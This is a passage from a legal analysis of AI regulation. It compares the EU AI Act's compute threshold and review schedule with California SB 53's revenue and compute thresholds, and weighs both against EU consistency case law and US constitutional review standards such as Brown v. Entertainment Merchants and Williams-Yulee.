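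The general review is much slower. As adopted in 2024, Article 112 requires a report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. At the rate in the example above, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 81 between August 2025, when the duties for new models began, and the first report. A review interval that suited the steel industry would be far too long for AI models, so the EU's defence under *Arcelor* depends mostly on Article 51(3).

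It is not obvious whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a dangerous model needs less computation, but cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because otherwise the systemic-risk category will fill up with ordinary models. The Commission could also keep 10^25 and designate the efficient models one by one, or use its power under Article 51(3) to add benchmarks. *Arcelor* does not require any particular choice. But it would be risky for the Commission not to examine the question, because it would then have no current reason to give a court.

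California's review is more frequent but weaker, because only the legislature can change the thresholds. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of both kinds of developer. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must consider whether developers can know in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check.

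Kaplan's post said that public estimates of how much computation Anthropic used have typically been too high. Outsiders may therefore have believed that SB 53 covered models it left out.

Other measures also have faults. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but objects that, as a limit, it would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Capability tests measure the danger most directly, but a developer can't run them until the model exists.

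### The company with no sales

Revenue has even less to do with danger than computation does. Two companies could train identical models with 2 × 10^26 operations, and SB 53 would require a catastrophic risk assessment from the one with $600 million in revenue but not from the one with $400 million.

California's legislature explained in its findings that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation might then be needed. This reasoning is close to the step-by-step approach. Politics also played a part, since an analysis for the California Assembly lists the higher revenue threshold among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

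The stated reason fits a small company with an old model, but not a start-up that has raised $3 billion from investors and trains a frontier model, even if it sells nothing. Such a company could easily afford a risk assessment.

The worst case is a developer that uses its model only internally. SB 53's duty on internal use applies only to large developers, and a company that never sells access to its models may have little revenue. The law requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others. So a company that used a frontier model solely to build the next one could have to do little more than report incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. New York's original test would have covered this company, because training such a model probably costs more than $100 million in computation.

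If a Member State used a revenue threshold in a law against loss of control, a court would probably accept that small companies need less paperwork. It would be less likely to accept that a rich company without customers needs protection from the cost of a safety test. Spending on training would be the better measure because it reflects both what a company can afford and roughly how powerful its model may be.

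### When American courts care about gaps

The state laws do not have to meet the EU's consistency requirement. An American court would first decide what kind of law it is reviewing. For an ordinary economic regulation, the state only has to show that a legislature could rationally have adopted it, and gaps in the law's coverage hardly matter.

The standard example, *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), resembles *Hartlauer*. Oklahoma barred opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription but exempted sellers of ready-made glasses. The Supreme Court upheld the law, holding that reform may take "one step at a time". Austria would have won easily under this test, which even allows judges to accept a reason that the legislature never gave.

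Gaps in a law's coverage become important when the law restricts speech because of its content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. The state said it wanted to keep children from becoming aggressive, but it did not restrict violent cartoons, although its own expert had found that they had similar effects. The law also let a parent or an uncle give a child the same games. The Court called the law "wildly underinclusive" and thought this raised serious doubts about whether California was pursuing its stated aim rather than disfavouring one kind of speaker.

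Four years later, the Court was more lenient about exceptions. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), it upheld, by five votes to four, a Florida rule that barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign donations. The rule still let their campaign committees ask and let the candidates write thank-you notes. Lanell Williams-Yulee, a candidate for county judge who had signed a letter asking for donations, mailed it to voters and posted it online, argued that these exceptions made the ban pointless. The majority held that a state need not deal with every part of a problem at once and may concentrate on its most pressing concerns.

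The two cases are consistent because the states left different things out of their bans. Florida had banned the request most likely to make people doubt a judge's fairness and allowed milder ones, whereas California had banned one medium and allowed others that, according to its own evidence, did much the same harm. The European Court of Justice drew a similar distinction when it objected to the growth of slot machines in Germany.

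SB 53 could face this stricter review because it makes companies publish information. American courts treat a duty to speak as a restriction on speech, but they are more lenient when the duty covers only plain facts about a product. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech. A developer might argue that its views on catastrophic risk are just as contestable. The state would answer that a report on whether a model can help make a weapon is closer to a safety label than to an opinion about hate speech. The state's view seems better, though a summary of future risks involves more judgement than a safety label does.

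Other duties would not raise this issue. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends letting California order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. That would regulate what a company does, so a court would probably apply the lenient test. The governor also wants baseline standards for all AI companies, which could close some of the gaps if "all" includes companies below the current thresholds.

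If a court reviewed SB 53's publication duties strictly, Kaplan's figures would help the challenger, because the legislature wanted information about the most advanced systems and the law now misses some models that have advanced the frontier. But an outdated threshold is weak evidence of the hidden motive that worried the Court in *Brown*. California chose a number that others had already used and ordered a yearly review of it. The law also applies regardless of a developer's views on AI risk.

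The state could add that SB 53 is partly a way of gathering evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an attempt to learn more about AI risks before legislating further, and treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions in implementing it. A law with that purpose can reasonably begin with a few companies. This defence would weaken if the Department of Technology recommended a new threshold year after year and the legislature ignored it.
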